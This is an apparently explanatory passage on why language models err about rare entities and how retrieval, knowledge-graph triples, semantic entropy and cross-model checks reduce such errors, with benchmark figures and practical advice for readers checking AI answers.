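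Some entities are consistently hard for learned search models to find. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) searched for randomly chosen entities using related topics, such as Romanesque architecture for a church called St Martin's. Contriever, a widely used search model, ranked the entity's opening Wikipedia paragraph in the top 50 of 800 about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random ranking. These searches did not name the entity, so they were much harder than a typical question about a particular person or river.

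However, software could predict fairly well from an entity's embedding how often the search would find it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 depending on the search model. A developer can therefore identify in advance the entities the search is likely to miss and add background information to the documents that mention them. Doing this raised a standard ranking score by an average of 4.5 points out of 100.

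Learned search sometimes works better than keyword search for rare entities. In tests by Pengpun and colleagues, it scored about 2 points higher overall and more than 6 points higher on rare entities. Their queries often began with names in other scripts, and keyword search cannot match a name in Tamil script with its English spelling.

### When retrieval helps and when it hurts

Retrieval can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 answered that George H. W. Bush went to Yale. But when the search returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, the model answered Texas A&M.

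The example comes from WiTQA, a dataset of 14,837 questions that Maekawa and colleagues built to find out when retrieval is worthwhile. They counted how often Wikipedia mentions each entity, and how often it mentions the entity together with the relation in the question, such as Bush and his education. Every model they tested improved when given a passage known to contain the answer, and even Flan-T5-small reached 78.1%. When given passages from real searches, GPT-3.5 did better on rare facts than from memory, but worse on popular ones.

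A simple formula shows why the same search can have opposite effects:

accuracy with retrieval = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If r is the chance that the search finds a useful passage, a is the model's accuracy with that passage, and b is its accuracy with a useless one, then accuracy with retrieval is ra + (1 − r)b. With r = 0.7, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, this is about 73%. That is a large improvement if the model's accuracy from memory is 20%, but a loss if it is 90%. In practice, b is probably higher for famous entities, because a model that can answer correctly from memory can sometimes do so despite a bad passage.

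Mallen and colleagues had already proposed adaptive retrieval to avoid the loss. Their system searched only when an entity's popularity was below a threshold and otherwise relied on the model's memory. This was more accurate than always searching or never searching. Maekawa and colleagues also considered how common the relation was, which improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

The relation a question asks about matters because an obscure fact about a well-known entity can be particularly hard to find. Wikipedia mentions the entity in many passages, but few of them contain the answer. For such questions, the search found a passage with the answer less than 60% of the time.

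A popularity threshold also requires the system to identify which entity the question is about. If someone asks about the Colorado River and means the one in Argentina, the system may look up the popularity of the much better-known American river and skip the search.

Newer models may have less need for a threshold. The table shows how many percentage points search added to Qwen3-VL's accuracy in Pengpun and colleagues' experiment. The last column covers the 5% of entities with Wikipedia articles in the fewest languages.

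| Model and search method | All entities | Fewest languages |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, keyword search | −4.9 | +12.6 |
| With reasoning, keyword search | +1.7 | +12.2 |
| With reasoning, learned search | +3.8 | +18.8 |

Without reasoning, keyword search helped Qwen3-VL with rare entities but reduced its accuracy overall, much as in WiTQA. The model searched more often, and its later searches increasingly repeated earlier ones word for word. With reasoning, it searched less, refined its queries more often and became more accurate in both groups. Reasoning without search made no significant difference on rare entities. This is good evidence that reasoning and search work well together in Qwen3-VL, but the researchers could not fully test the combination in a second model family.

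### Passages compared with triples

A system can also retrieve triples from a database. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared triples with passages using LTGen, a benchmark about entities with 10 to 100,000 Wikipedia page views a month. One question asks which sport Zsolt Hirling is known for, and the triple *Zsolt Hirling, sport, rowing* contains the answer.

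The table shows how often a model's reply to the short questions contained at least one correct answer.

| Information supplied | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 41% |
| Wikipedia passages | 48% | 51% |
| Wikidata triples | 74% | 77% |
| Both | 74% | 76% |

Prompts with triples were also about 30% shorter than prompts with passages. For the more popular entities, passages helped little and sometimes made the answers worse, but they became more useful as entities became rarer.

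The comparison favours triples, though, because GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikidata triples, so Wikidata was certain to contain the answers and Wikipedia's text might not. The researchers also excluded entities with fewer than five triples. For a river with a Wikidata entry but no Wikipedia article, triples may be the only option, though they may give little more than its country and length.

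Here too, the system's main weakness was identifying the entity. It found 67% of the relations it needed for the short questions, but 99% when the researchers told it which entity each question was about. Nearly all of the missing relations were therefore due to the system looking up the wrong entity or none at all.

### How well models with search handle rare entities

The best system that Pengpun and colleagues tested made errors on 31.1% of rare entities, compared with 8.4% of the others. They counted an entity as rare if it was in the bottom 5% on any of 15 measures, including page views, article length and number of Wikidata statements.

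Some of those errors were only differences in how the model wrote the title, namely name formats and Wikipedia variants. Excluding these, the error rates are about 23% and 6%. Search therefore reduces the disadvantage of rare entities but does not remove it, at least for a fairly small model working across languages.

Commercial systems had similar trouble in 2025. In *CRAG-MM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three of them, all with web search, on questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. For example, a user might look at a book and ask what else its author has written.

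| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| Gemini | 58.2% | 38.7% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 45.7% | 48.5% | 5.8% |

The systems did worse on less popular entities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to two causes: these entities are harder to recognise in a photograph, and less information about them is available. Someone who types the entity's name avoids the first problem, so these error rates are probably too high for ordinary text questions. Newer models have since replaced all three systems.

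The same benchmark shows that search can lead a model to answer more questions without reducing its wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined fewer questions when it received search results. Its correct answers rose from 37% to 50%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 25% to 28%. GPT-5 mini gave more correct answers with search, and its wrong answers fell slightly, from 19% to 17%.

### Comparing several answers

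If no document is available, another option is to ask the model the same question several times. A model that has learned the answer should keep giving it, while one that hasn't may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday.

Simply comparing the wording does not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

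1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Another model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Software calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The simplest version uses the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

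Here k is the number of groups, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their shares. Suppose someone asks ten times where an obscure painter was born.

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| the same town ten times | 0 |
| one town nine times, another once | 0.33 |
| four towns, named 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 |

A high value is a warning that the model may be guessing. A developer can then have it abstain above a chosen threshold.

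Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that did not account for meaning. The method is useful, but it misses many wrong answers and flags some right ones. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about the launch of a television service, although both were right.

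Farquhar and colleagues also tested biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Software split the biographies into 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the software measured how well these answers agreed with the claim and with each other. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The result suggests that the method can work for little-known people, but the sample is small and includes no famous people for comparison.

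In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) also scored each part of a reply separately. They checked each statement against further replies to the same request and measured the share of those replies that did not support it. In their illustration, a sentence calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist and dates her Nobel Prize to 1901 instead of 1903. The year has an uncertainty score of 0.81 and "Polish physicist" has a score of 0.08, so a reader would know to look up the year.

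This kind of check takes 10 to 20 times as long as a single reply because the model has to generate the extra replies. Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector to predict the disagreement from the model's internal activity, which adds less than 3% to the processing time. It worked well, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94 across five models, but each model needed its own detector. Because the detector learned from disagreement between replies rather than from whether statements were true, it is unlikely to catch an error that the model makes every time.

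### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked models each question 15 more times and separated wrong answers that never changed from those that did. Semantic entropy detected the changing errors well, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For the unchanging errors, the AUCs were 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This is partly true by definition, since an answer that never changes has a semantic entropy of zero. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the method can rate them as riskier than the repeated errors.

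Larger models made fewer errors that changed when a question was repeated, but the number of errors that stayed the same was about level or rose slightly. Repeating a question may therefore become a less useful check as models improve. Tan and colleagues did not break down their results by entity popularity.

Models probably make both varying and repeated errors about rare entities. A model with no information about someone's birthday has no basis for favoring one date, so its guesses should vary. But if its only information is that a person lived in eighteenth-century France, it may call them a peasant every time. It may also consistently attribute the earlier novel called *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote the better-known one. Agreement between answers is least informative when a stereotype or a famous namesake suggests an obvious wrong answer.

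Asking a different model can help catch errors that one model repeats. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. That figure may be higher when a rare entity has a famous namesake, because different models train on much of the same text.

### Who can use each method

The methods differ a good deal in cost, and readers cannot use all of them.

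| Method | Who can use it | Cost | Main problem left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every time | developers and readers | a search and a longer prompt | missing documents and namesakes |
| Search only for rare entities | developers | popularity data for each entity | obscure facts about famous entities |
| Semantic entropy | mainly developers | about ten answers, plus grouping | errors the model repeats |
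| Detector inside the model | developers with access to its internal activity | training for each model | errors the model repeats |
| Ask a second model | developers and readers | one more answer | errors both models make |

### What a reader can do

The safest approach is to supply a reliable document about the subject and ask for a description based only on that document. This avoids the search, where most of the errors in Pengpun and colleagues' test began. Pasting the text is better than giving a link, since a link led to ChatGPT's false summary in Walters v. OpenAI.

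A reader without a document can ask for sources and open them. A link alone is weak evidence that a claim is true, as the false overviews of Wolf River Electric showed. Searching each page for the subject's name, and then for the claim, takes less than a minute. If no source supports the claim, it could still be true, but the reader has no good reason to rely on it.

A biography can match its source perfectly and still describe the wrong person, so readers should check identity before details. They can do this by comparing the source with something they already know, such as the person's country, profession or approximate age. For a place or a company, the region or line of business may be enough. Including that information in the request also helps, as in "the Colorado River in Argentina".

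Wikipedia's "What links here" tool lists the other articles that link to a page, which can help readers find more information about the right subject. Braslavski and colleagues collected such articles as extra evidence on their rare entities, because a link leads to one particular entity, while a search for a name may return several.

To check an important fact, such as a date or a birthplace, a reader can also ask the same short question in several new conversations, where the model cannot see and repeat its earlier answer, or try another company's model. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete. The reader still needs a source even when they all agree.
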